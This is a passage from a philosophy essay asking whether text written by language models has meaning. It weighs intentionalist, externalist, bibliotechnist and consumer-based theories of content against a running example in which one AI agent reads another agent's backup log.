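Other critics deny that meaning depends so completely on intention. Toril Moi, whom Siraganian quotes, says that the walker recognises the words in the sand as words at once, and could turn them back into mere marks only by a kind of willed forgetting. Siraganian answers that in reading them Moi has already treated them as intended. But the walker could drop that assumption when she learns about the waves and still tell a friend what the lines say. Bewes, in *What if?*, argues that intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining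 it. He cites Toni Morrison, who found the history of Africans and African Americans in the works of Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. That example is less useful here, because the fact that a book can mean more than its author intended doesn't show that a text with no author can have meaning.

The wave poem is also an odd model for A's log. The waves produced Wordsworth's stanzas by a very unlikely accident, whereas A would probably have written something else if the backup had succeeded. Accident is therefore a poor explanation of A's line. This dependence on the facts does not amount to an intention, since a tree's rings also depend on its age without the tree intending to communicate it.

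Whether A had an intention depends partly on what an intention is. Michaels, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, holds that it belongs to the description of what the writer is doing and is not a private event in the head that comes before the writing. One finds it by asking "Why are you saying that?" He borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who says "bububu" and means that he will go for a walk if it doesn't rain. Michaels thinks this is possible if it makes sense to the speaker, even with no audience. The engineer could put Anscombe's question to A, and A might well reply that the old copy was the only good one left. A follower of Michaels could object that this reply is just more text and gives no reason that A had, but he would have to show that A was not doing anything when it wrote the line, and the absence of a private mental event would not show that.

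### Understanding as recovering an intention

Computational linguists know a more exact version of the argument from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions:

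$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Each member of *M* is a pair (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that someone can use *e* to convey. The intention concerns something outside language. Understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it.

Bender and Koller also recognise standing meaning, which an expression keeps across the situations where people use it. If the engineer says "It's cold in the server room", the standing meaning concerns the temperature, but she may intend a colleague to turn down the cooling. The colleague works out the standing meaning first, then uses what he knows about her and the situation to work out her intention. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning, because its training data contain expressions without the intentions.

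Bender and Koller illustrate this view with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely good at finding patterns but knows no English and cannot see the islands. Once it can predict how the second islander would answer the first, it cuts the cable and answers in her place.

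This may work for small talk. Then the first islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what her friend thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can reply with the sort of praise that usually follows such messages. The islander may be satisfied with that. Bender and Koller say this is because she gives the reply its meaning, not because the octopus understood her instructions or its own answer. They think the octopus finally fails when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks.

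The bear example is no longer a good test for language models. A current chat assistant, trained on far more text than two islanders could exchange, can give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Many models now also train on images, so a claim about systems trained only on form doesn't cover them. But the catapult example matters more to the argument, because the octopus succeeds in it and Bender and Koller still deny that it understood.

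The octopus interprets text as well as generating it. It cannot recover the intention behind the message about the catapult. The islander can recover intentions, but the octopus's reply has none behind it, so by Bender and Koller's definition she does not understand the reply, even though she is fluent in English. For the same reason, the engineer does not understand A's log line, although she seemed to be the one clear case of understanding in the chain.

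One could look for the missing intention in the people who set up the system. If a programmer had written a simple script that prints "BACKUP FAILED", she would have meant the message to report a failure, and the engineer could recover that intention. The company that installed A intended it to report problems but had no intention about this particular copy, and nobody composed the sentence in advance. On this account, the engineer would understand the script's message but not the fuller one from A, which is hard to believe.

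Standing meaning offers a better solution. The engineer can recover what the English words conventionally mean, and stop there if nobody intended anything further. But then she has found a meaning in the line without supplying it. Bender and Koller's definitions allow this, so the claim that A's line means nothing needs a further argument.

### From one ambiguous word to all words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a two-premise argument for the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models cannot plausibly have them.

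Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with a woman, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" could mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. Suppose she believes it is the animal, but everyone around her can see that it is the equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had a more natural reading that would have made it true. This also counts against Collins and Skover, because the listeners' agreement on a meaning did not make it the meaning of what she said.

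Reports are an exception. If Sita overhears the sentence and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, the first speaker's intention determines the meaning, and Sita may not know what she has reported. But if she is speaking for herself, it would be strange to use the sentence without knowing which kind of bat it is.

A speaker's intentions determine what pronouns refer to and what a comparison is relative to, as well as which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" would usually be about Maya's glasses, but it could be about Sita's if Sita needs them to see that far. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a boy of 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye took the average height of five-year-olds from ChatGPT, although their paper argues that ChatGPT's outputs are meaningless.

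They then extend the argument to words that are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and any set of them would fit infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give them a meaning in English, but conventions are arbitrary and differ from place to place, so something has to determine which ones apply on a particular occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English, and Sita's intention determines which of the two she is speaking. She cannot mean just anything she likes. In Toronto she could not properly use "boot" in the British sense, because she could not expect Canadians to think of a car. But she would not be using the conventions of any language unless she had some belief about what the words mean, some intention to express something and some idea of how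 others will take it.

This step is less secure than the one about "bat". An ambiguous word has two meanings in English, so something has to select one. It is less clear that a speaker's intention has to select English as the language being used. Externalists hold that facts outside a speaker's mind fix what her words refer to, and they reply that a word's history of use in a community may be enough.

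Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the attitudes they require to be implicit, since a child can speak without having the concept of a convention. Implicit attitudes show in behaviour even if the speaker could not state them. An implicit belief about a word is a mental representation that corresponds to the word and reflects what it contributes to the truth of sentences. An implicit intention is a link from such representations to behaviour. For example, Sita intends to say that the animal is stuck if her thought that it is stuck explains why she says the words.

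They give several reasons for denying models even this much. Tokenization software groups characters by how often they occur together, so information about which pieces carry meaning is lost at the start. Each token then gets a fixed number, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. The same type of network can also train on images, proteins or brain scans. Since it works only on vectors, they argue, it cannot distinguish those that encode English from those that encode the brain activity of a fish.

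They also point to training, which teaches a model only to predict tokens. Any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention is to predict the missing one. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she answers from her memory that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops at West 4th Street. A model has no memories of the neighbourhood or the train. Its sampling program may also select at random between tokens that lead to different claims, whereas Sita chooses between ways of expressing a single belief.

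Another reply, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Someone who uses "and" correctly will infer a joint statement from its two parts, and each part from the joint statement. A model may also follow this pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an AND gate in a circuit follows it too, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood. "And" joins statements only if there is a statement on each side, so the word cannot have meaning unless the rest of the text does.

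### Ersatz meaning

If models' outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people find them so easy to read. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by adapting an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." The ant has asserted nothing. But readers who come across the trail will automatically take it to be about an animal or a piece of equipment, depending on which concept comes to mind, even if they know how it got there. In effect, they pretend that a competent speaker of English wrote it, though when pressed they will agree that the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning attributed through this pretence *ersatz* meaning, and they think models' outputs have no other kind.

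Readers may become harder to fool. In *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, Bajohr describes the standard expectation that a human wrote any unknown text, and argues that readers will begin to doubt this as machine writing spreads. But Sita, the engineer, does not have to be fooled in order to pretend. She has no doubt about where the log came from, and she still reads it as a message.

Readers can gain real knowledge from ersatz meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because any other reading would make the reply irrelevant and obviously false. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a reader who took it to mean the sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood, but would have made a bad choice for someone who wants to learn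 something. They can explain their own use of ChatGPT in the same way, though they leave open how such knowledge works. If the chatbot asserts nothing, its reader cannot be relying on testimony.

Pretence cannot be the whole explanation. If an ant's trail happened to look like A's log line on the night the backup failed, the engineer could pretend in exactly the same way and form a true belief, but she would not know that the backup had failed. A's line can give her that knowledge because A tends to produce such lines when backups fail. This connection between the words, read as ordinary English, and the state of the disk existed before she read anything. So even if she supplies the meaning, she does not supply the connection that lets her learn from the line, and an account of A's text has to explain where that connection comes from.

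### Whether a word always gets the same vector

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that "bat" gets the same vector in each example sentence, irrespective of context. This is true only at the point where text enters the model. In later layers, attention changes the vector according to the earlier tokens, as in Keller and Eisenmann's example of "bat" after "baseball". A prompt about squeaking in the attic and one about cricket practice will therefore produce different hidden states at "bat" in those layers, and the model computes its next token from these later states.

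The correction has limits. In a model of this kind, attention covers only the text so far, so if the sentence about the window stands alone, the only context the hidden state at "bat" can reflect is the "A" before it. The state at "window" can reflect all the words that precede it. Sita might also say the same words on two occasions with different things in mind, because she has seen different things. A text-only model computes the same states whenever it receives the same text, so any difference in what it "has in mind" must come from a difference in the text.

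Some of the other technical arguments have a similar weakness. Tokens are often not units of meaning, but neither are letters, and people can still read words made of them. The tokens matter less than what the later layers build from them. A network trained on proteins may have the same architecture as one trained on English, but their weights differ, and the weights hold whatever each has learned. The argument from training also proves too much. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but it doesn't follow that people's beliefs are all about reproduction.

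The argument about random choice is better, but it applies only in some cases. If B's reply was about equally likely to begin with "keep" or "delete", it is hard to claim that B already intended to say it would keep the file. If nearly all the probability was on "keep", or was split between "keep" and its synonym "retain", the random choice gives no reason to deny that B had this intention.

Once the point about vectors is corrected, models come closer to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard. They define an implicit intention as a link between an inner representation and the words it explains. A hidden state that differs between animals and sports equipment, and that makes the model more likely to produce "bat", could be one end of such a link. It is still disputed whether that state represents an animal or only sums up the kind of text in which people write about animals. Hattiangadi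 and Schoubye say that vectors, like marks on paper, allow endless interpretations, and this is as true of later layers as of the first.

But patterns of activity in Sita's brain also allow endless interpretations until something connects them with bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that implicit beliefs carry information because their parts correspond to things in the world and vary with the properties of those things. A model's states might do the same indirectly, through the writing of people who have seen bats. If they do, the argument's second premise is false. The argument therefore shows only that if intentions are necessary for meaning, and if nothing in a model represents anything beyond text, then the model's outputs have only the meaning that readers pretend they have. The facts about tokens and vectors do not establish the second condition.

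### When the reader is a machine

Hattiangadi and Schoubye write about human readers, and they also say that models cannot interpret anyone else's communicative intentions. If they are right, B cannot supply even ersatz meaning. Sita can pretend that the ant's trail is about an animal because she has a concept of the animal. To pretend that A was reporting a failed backup, B would need the concept of a backup and some grasp of what it means to report something. On this view, the log line had no meaning of any kind when A wrote it or when B acted on it. It acquired an ersatz meaning only when the engineer read it a week later.

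The old copy stayed on the disk anyway. Someone who holds this view can say that B responded to patterns in the marks, as the crude script does when it looks for "do not delete". Katz describes a text by Rhea Myers that exploits this sort of reading. Myers mixed words from a list of negative terms with words from Wikipedia's article on the digital humanities, so that an algorithm would classify the resulting gibberish as criticism of the field. Myers had an intention in producing the text, but an algorithm that only added up negative words would not recover it.

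B is much harder to fool than a word count, perhaps because it trained on text by people who read and answered one another. It could have learned to respond like a reader pretending that A meant something, without pretending anything itself. In that case, people's habits of interpretation affect what B does even though no person reads the log. An LLM judge that grades a summary of the log would be similar. There would be no fact about what the log means for the summary to get right, but there would be a fact about how a competent person would interpret the log, and the judge's grade could predict that well or badly.

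If one instead relaxes the view so that B has the concepts it needs to supply ersatz meaning, then A has those concepts too when A and B are the same model. If those concepts helped to produce the log line, A comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's condition for meaning something by it, and B has nothing to supply. B could supply a missing meaning only if A's concepts played no part in producing the words, for example because the sampling program drew an unlikely token or somebody else inserted the sentence into A's output.

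## The view that words carry public meaning

Many philosophers of language would say that A's log line meant something before anyone read it, because people had been using "backup" and "delete" for decades. These philosophers, called semantic externalists, think that what a word refers to depends at least partly on facts outside the speaker's head. If this extends to machines, A could write a sentence with a definite meaning without understanding any of it.

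### Referring to Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to language models. They imagine a man called Luke who has never heard of Peano and reads a one-sentence article: "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke repeats this to someone. What he says is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But if Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his only belief about Peano, it would refer to Gödel, and what he said would be true.

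Luke refers to Peano because of where he got the name. On Saul Kripke's account, someone first gave the name to Peano, and it passed from person to person until it reached the article and then Luke. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. People there who know no chemistry may have the same beliefs about "water" as people here, but their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O.

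Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases to answer Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They reply that the training data are "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". A model picks up "Peano" from people who used it to refer to Peano, much as Luke did. An ant's trail that happens to spell the name has no such history, so externalists can say that the trail means nothing without saying the same of A's line. But Mandelkern and Linzen are cautious about whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the way that Luke does.

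### Whether history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not settle what it refers to. His argument depends on the principle that explaining why one thing is so rather than another requires citing a difference between the two cases. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops in about a tenth of people with untreated syphilis, and his friends José and Maryan do not. If neither friend had syphilis, John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, but it would not explain why he has it and another patient with untreated syphilis doesn't.

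The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because XYZ had no part in that history. But it cannot explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since every sample of H2O that anyone called water also contained oxygen. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who might use "water" only around pure samples of H2O. But a chemist who wants a warm water bath for a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotope-sensitive study will not. An externalist who refuses to mention speakers' beliefs then has trouble saying which of these uses ordinary speakers defer to.

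This is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference, but a weaker objection to the claim about models. Something about how people used "water" settled that it refers to the liquid and not to oxygen before any model trained on the word. A model only has to inherit the result. Ostertag accepts that models could in principle do this if they had the right intentions, or if borrowing a word did not require them, but he doubts that either is true.

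### Intending to use a word as others do

Kripke thought that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for her pet aardvark, she is not referring to the emperor when she calls the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this requirement against Mandelkern and Linzen. In their version of the Peano story, the reader defers to the author because the text gave her a concept of Peano, which explains her later uses of the name. To name an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They think a model has no such concepts, so it cannot defer to anyone and its words inherit no reference.

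The aardvark case shows only that an intention to do something new with a name can break the chain. Continuing the chain might need only the absence of such an intention. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Kripke added his intention requirement to deal with reused names, as when someone names a dog after Castro. A had not decided to use "backup" for anything new. Grindrod also draws on Emma Borg's argument that speakers may have needed intentions to set up a convention without needing them every time they follow it.

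Mandelkern and Linzen think that any intention a speaker needs must be very slight, perhaps a general intention to take part in a linguistic community, which most people could not put into words. They know of no clear argument that models have or lack such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention would not determine which kind of bat a sentence is about. This is a real gap in the externalist account. One way to fill it is Eliot Michaelson's proposal that reference can depend on what happens after someone uses a word, including how the conversation continues. If A wrote in the next entry that Monday's copy was still intact, for example, that might help make "the old copy" refer to Monday's.

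### The dominant causal source

Other externalists do without the intention altogether. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that philosophers have based their theories of meaning too closely on human beings. One of their examples is SmartCredit, an AI system whose output seems to be about a particular person even though some of the information in its network is false of that person.

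They explain this with mental files, the bundles of information that people associate with names. What a file is about depends on where its information came from, so a file can be about Peano even if much of the information in it is false of him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the resulting principle for machines, that a system can denote an object if the object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training.

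Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so a model's training data may contain no dominant source for the name. If the dominant source is the famous boxer, the model refers to him even when it gives another Muhammad his credit score. They add that effects do not in general represent their causes, so reference requires more than a causal source.

The Muhammad case counts against the principle as worded, but the wording seems easy to improve. When a model reports a credit score, most of its information about this Muhammad comes from the bank's records in its prompt, and those records came from the customer. A's log line requires the same change, because A was trained long before anyone made the old copy. An externalist can handle both cases by counting the prompt as a source. It is harder to answer the more general objection that a model's hidden states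 have countless causes, including the electricity supply, and that the principle does not explain why the model's words are about some of those causes and not others.

### Linguistic and mental content

Grindrod thinks much of the debate has applied the wrong kind of theory. Some theories explain how mental states get their content, and others explain how words and utterances get theirs. Philosophers tend to apply the first kind to models. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, for example, ask whether a model's internal states have causal links to things in the world and whether training has given the model a function that involves the world. They suggest that later training on human feedback can provide such a function, since people reward true answers.

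Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's text has meaning, when models already produced impressive text without it. He concedes that a model trained only to predict words probably fails these tests. But people wonder about models because of the text they produce, and theories of linguistic content explain what it takes to produce meaningful text.

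Grindrod applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory that a name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers in the practice can recognise the bearer and deal with it directly, so they can add information. Consumers only take in what the producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet people use it to refer to him in the fullest sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. He cites their flexible answers to questions and their success at labelling names in text as evidence that they have absorbed the information they need. The labelling task for "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for instance, is to mark Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation.

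Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because names can be ambiguous. Grindrod drops that condition and relies on proposals such as Michaelson's to deal with ambiguity. He draws a similar conclusion about models from Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains what words mean by the purposes that keep speakers and hearers reproducing them.

Describing models as consumers suits a chatbot that discusses Aristotle better than it suits A. A ran the backup, received the error, and then passed on information about it that nobody else had at the time. If the engineer later calls the night's run "the 02:10 failure", she depends on A roughly as a consumer depends on a producer. But Evans's producers can also recognise the thing they are talking about, and it is debatable whether handling a file through its path and timestamp is enough for that.

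### Copying without understanding

A library can pass on the contents of its books without understanding them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that language models are a cultural technology of the same kind. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop this into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

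They distinguish basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning, which by their definition only an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The words in a printed copy have derivative meaning, which comes from their causal connection to hers. No one has to supervise the copying. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the new page still refers to the poet.

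Language models mostly write sentences that nobody has written before, so their output is not a copy in this simple sense. Lederman and Mahowald approach this difficulty by considering n-gram models, programs that choose each word by looking at the *n* − 1 words before it. If *n* is very large, say 1,000, the program in effect copies passages from its data, and its output means what those passages mean.

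At the other extreme, a unigram model draws single words at random. Each word is a copy of a meaningful word, but the output is nearly always gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald judge that if the model happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of letters. The individual words would have their meanings, but the model would not have carried over what they call the "glue" that binds words into a sentence.

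A third program shows how a new sentence could have the glue. It replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data, so the line about Shakespeare might become "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful. The program took the name from its data and kept the structure of the original sentence.

A model can preserve grammar and still produce nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model has to preserve intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand an instance of it in line with the conventions of English. Their rough test of whether a model is sensitive to intelligibility is whether it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and gibberish when trained on gibberish. Modern models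 pass, but a bigram model, which looks back only one word, does not reliably pass. When it writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", "Shakespeare" influences "plays" only through "wrote".

On this view, language models can produce meaningful words even though they train on fragments of words. A program that worked letter by letter would still produce derivatively meaningful words if it was sensitive to the fact that letters form words. On this account, A's line is meaningful even if A has no idea what a backup is.

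### The dilemma about intelligibility

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* has meaning, but only because the copier preserves what Rachel Carson meant. They present bibliotechnists with a dilemma about whether understanding a model's output requires the reader and the model to converge on an interpretation. If it doesn't, intelligibility is too easy to achieve, because any string makes sense in some possible language, and the output has only the ersatz meaning that readers pretend it has. If it does, no one can understand the output, because a model without intentions has no interpretation to converge on.

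A bibliotechnist can reply that the definition mentions the conventions of English, not those of any possible language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that only an intention could make A's line English. But the accidental photocopy is in English because the original was, even though the copier intended nothing. The language of the training data and the prompt could likewise make A's line English. So the dilemma is a problem only for someone who already accepts that the producer of a text must choose its language.

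Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models are sensitive to statistics rather than to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on the community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same things. That seems right, but the example changes only what the sentences mean, since the texts would still be intelligible to the people who wrote them. Externalists already accept that two internally identical speakers can mean different things, as the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth do.

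The copying analogy is limited because A's line, unlike a copy of Carson's book, has no original message to preserve. A can inherit the meanings of its words and the ways English combines them, but no source text contains the particular claim about 02:10.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism can explain new sentences made of old words, but they are less sure about new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. The task requires a name that no one in the training data used for him, so if GPT-4 succeeded, it could not have copied the reference.

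Their second case is harder for bibliotechnism. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe it. Those parts did not exist until the model drew them.

If such names refer and models have no intentions, the reference must come from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources:

- **The people who gave feedback in training.** Models without this stage can probably do the task too, and their text seems no less meaningful.
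- **The model's creators.** The maker of a thermometer intends any reading to stand for the temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A program that generated prompts at random might produce this one by chance, and the new name would still seem to refer.
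- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising source. Cappelen and Dever, for instance, assign whatever meaning would give the interpreter the most knowledge. But imagine a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from it, yet it would not have said a word of English.

Standard theories say that someone who introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. So if the new names refer, either models have intentions or philosophers need another theory of how names begin. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these cases are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists can accept this most easily, because they think a system has these attitudes if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Having these attitudes would not imply that models are conscious.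 Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies that the new names refer.

That denial is quite plausible for "Marion Starlight". Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and were guillotined with him, so much of the description fits them too. If the name refers specifically to Robespierre, something in the model may have to determine that. If nothing does, the name has no fixed referent, and readers who chose Robespierre made a good guess.

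The picture is a better case, and agents produce similar ones all the time. Suppose A saves the salvageable files under the new name "heron" and writes in the log, "heron is incomplete; do not restore from it." It is hard to deny that "heron" refers to those files, because B can use the name to open them. But a bibliotechnist has a good explanation, which is that the designers of the file system, much like the maker of the thermometer, intended any name a program gives a file to stand for that file. That explanation doesn't cover the names in the picture, because no such system connects them to the shapes.

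### Getting the meaning right without understanding

If A's line has a public meaning, a reader can be wrong about it. A summary that reduces the log to "one backup failure" leaves out part of the log's meaning, and an LLM judge that gives the summary full marks has made a mistake, whether or not a person ever checks. This is true even if A understood and intended nothing.

The meanings of English words don't fully determine what "the old copy" refers to, though, because that also depends on context. Grindrod admits that theories that don't appeal to speakers' intentions usually rely on things like pointing and tone of voice, which models have little access to. If the disk holds two earlier copies, there may be no fact about which one the phrase refers to.

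A reader can also be right about a text without understanding it. Luke can pass on the sentence about Peano to someone who finds it interesting, even if he has no idea what it means for arithmetic to be incomplete. Likewise, if B writes "A reports a failed backup" in a summary, that can be true and about the right backup even if B doesn't understand A's text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appealing to history risks making reference look too thin, as if it only linked a model's word through the training data to a human use and then to an object. If words can refer this easily, the fact that they do reveals less about whoever uses them.

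Externalism therefore allows B to understand a sentence that A did not understand, because the sentence does not depend on A for its meaning. But it gives no reason to think that B does understand it. An externalist who believes that B understood the log would have to explain what B has that Luke lacks. One difference is that B can find the copy that A's sentence is about and leave it alone, whereas Luke can do little with his sentence except repeat it.

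## The view that the user of a sign fixes its content

Some philosophers think that what a sign is about depends on whoever uses it rather than on whatever produced it. For example, a forester can count an oak's rings to find its age, and their widths suggest which summers were dry, though the oak understood none of this when it grew them. If this view is right, an AI could grasp something in another AI's text that the other did not grasp when writing it.

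The forester has to do more than look, because a ring correlates with many things at once. A narrow ring is evidence of a dry summer, low rivers and caterpillar damage to the leaves. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give the similar example of a red face, which may be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment. A historian of droughts and an entomologist could use the same ring as a sign of different events, and nothing in the wood makes only one use correct.

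### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's "Biosemantics" (1989) is a classic statement of this approach. She holds that a sign or an inner state represents whatever must be true for its consumer, which may be an animal or a part of one, to do its job in the normal way. That job is whatever earlier consumers of the same kind did that explains why the kind survived. "Normal" means as on the occasions when this worked, even if those were rare. For example, the job of the eyeblink reflex is to keep dirt out of the eye, even though it mostly fires when there is no dirt to keep out.

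One of Millikan's examples is a bacterium that contains tiny magnets and cannot tolerate oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull it towards magnetic north and so also down, away from the oxygen near the surface. The pull correlates best with the magnetic field, but following it helps the bacterium only if it leads to water with less oxygen. So on her theory the pull represents the direction of oxygen-poor water. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water and the bacterium swims up and dies, the pull has misrepresented where the safe water was.

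Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, applies the same idea to beliefs. The consumer of her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet is the part of her mind that makes decisions. For the belief to help her stay dry in the way such beliefs are supposed to, there has to be an umbrella in the closet. She might also stay dry because the rain stopped, but then the belief would not have helped.

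Honeybees show how specific this kind of content can be. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the bees that watch, who are the consumers of the sign, fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, supposes that two seconds of vertical waggling corresponds to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The consumers' flight also depends on gravity staying constant and helps the hive to survive, but both are true of every dance. Only the nectar's location explains why this dance should lead to this flight. Shea adds that a consumer doesn't need to read or interpret the sign, but only has to react to it in a particular way.

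Millikan also requires a producer whose job is to make the sign for the consumer. Dancing bees and the bees that watch them evolved together, but oaks did not evolve to inform foresters. So by her standard, the forester's belief about the dry summer is a representation, and the tree ring is only evidence for it. Someone can therefore form thoughts with content by reading marks, without giving the marks any content.

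Shea's own theory does not rely on consumers, because signals in a brain run in many directions between many areas, and it is hard to find one part that takes in the representations and turns them into behaviour. He starts with the tasks that a whole system performs. These are outcomes that it produces reliably in varying circumstances and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has stabilised. An inner state represents the condition whose correlation with that state explains how the system manages the task. A match in structure, like that between a map and a town, can replace the correlation. But Shea thinks that the older, consumer-based theory works well for animal signals, where the sign is external and passes from one animal to another. A's log line is also external, so the difficulty of finding a consumer does not arise.

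### What a receiver adds

The philosopher David Lewis studied the relation between producer and consumer as a game. A sender observes which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of two acts, and both players gain if the act suits the state. Two arrangements work equally well, since either signal can go with either state. In 1969 Lewis explained how rational players who know each other's aims could keep to one of them. Brian Skyrms later showed that players can arrive at an arrangement by repeating whatever has worked, even if they aren't rational and know nothing about each other.

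The sender can be simpler still. Suppose that wet and dry summers are equally likely, and that an oak grows a wide ring in 90 per cent of wet summers and a narrow ring in 90 per cent of dry ones. The oak gains nothing from this and never changes how it responds to the weather. A receiver that cannot observe the weather gets each new ring and chooses between two acts, one rewarded after a wet summer and the other after a dry one. At first it chooses at random and is right half the time. But after a wide ring the wet-summer act is rewarded nine times as often as the other, and after a narrow ring the reverse is true. If the receiver learns from these rewards, it will be right 90 per cent of the time.

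A wide ring raises the probability of a wet summer from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of a dry one from 0.5 to 0.1. The information it carries about the summer, in bits, is therefore

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53$$

A narrow ring carries the same amount of information. The same calculation works for information about the receiver's act. Before the receiver learns, a ring makes neither act more likely. Afterwards, a wide ring raises the probability of the wet-summer act from 0.5 to 1, so it carries one bit of information about the act.

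| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that suit the summer | 50% | 90% |
| Information in a ring about the summer | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Information in a ring about the receiver's act | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The receiver has added a use for the rings but no information about the weather, since all of that was already in the wood. This use makes mistakes possible. A wide ring after a dry summer used to be just another ring, but now it leads the receiver to do the wrong thing. The use also picks out one of the things the rings correlate with. Even if wide rings went with an absence of caterpillars 95 per cent of the time, the receiver's success would still depend on the rain.

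This is less than the forester has. A device with two levers could learn to do it without any idea of what rain or a tree is.

### B as a consumer of A's text

When B reads the log line and keeps the old copy, it does its job only if somebody still needs that copy. On the consumer view, the state that guides B's decision therefore represents that the copy is still needed. This content is narrower than the meaning of A's sentence, because B's job doesn't depend on whether the backup failed at 02:10 or 03:10. A model compiling a timeline of the night's faults would need the time to be right, so its states would represent the time as well.

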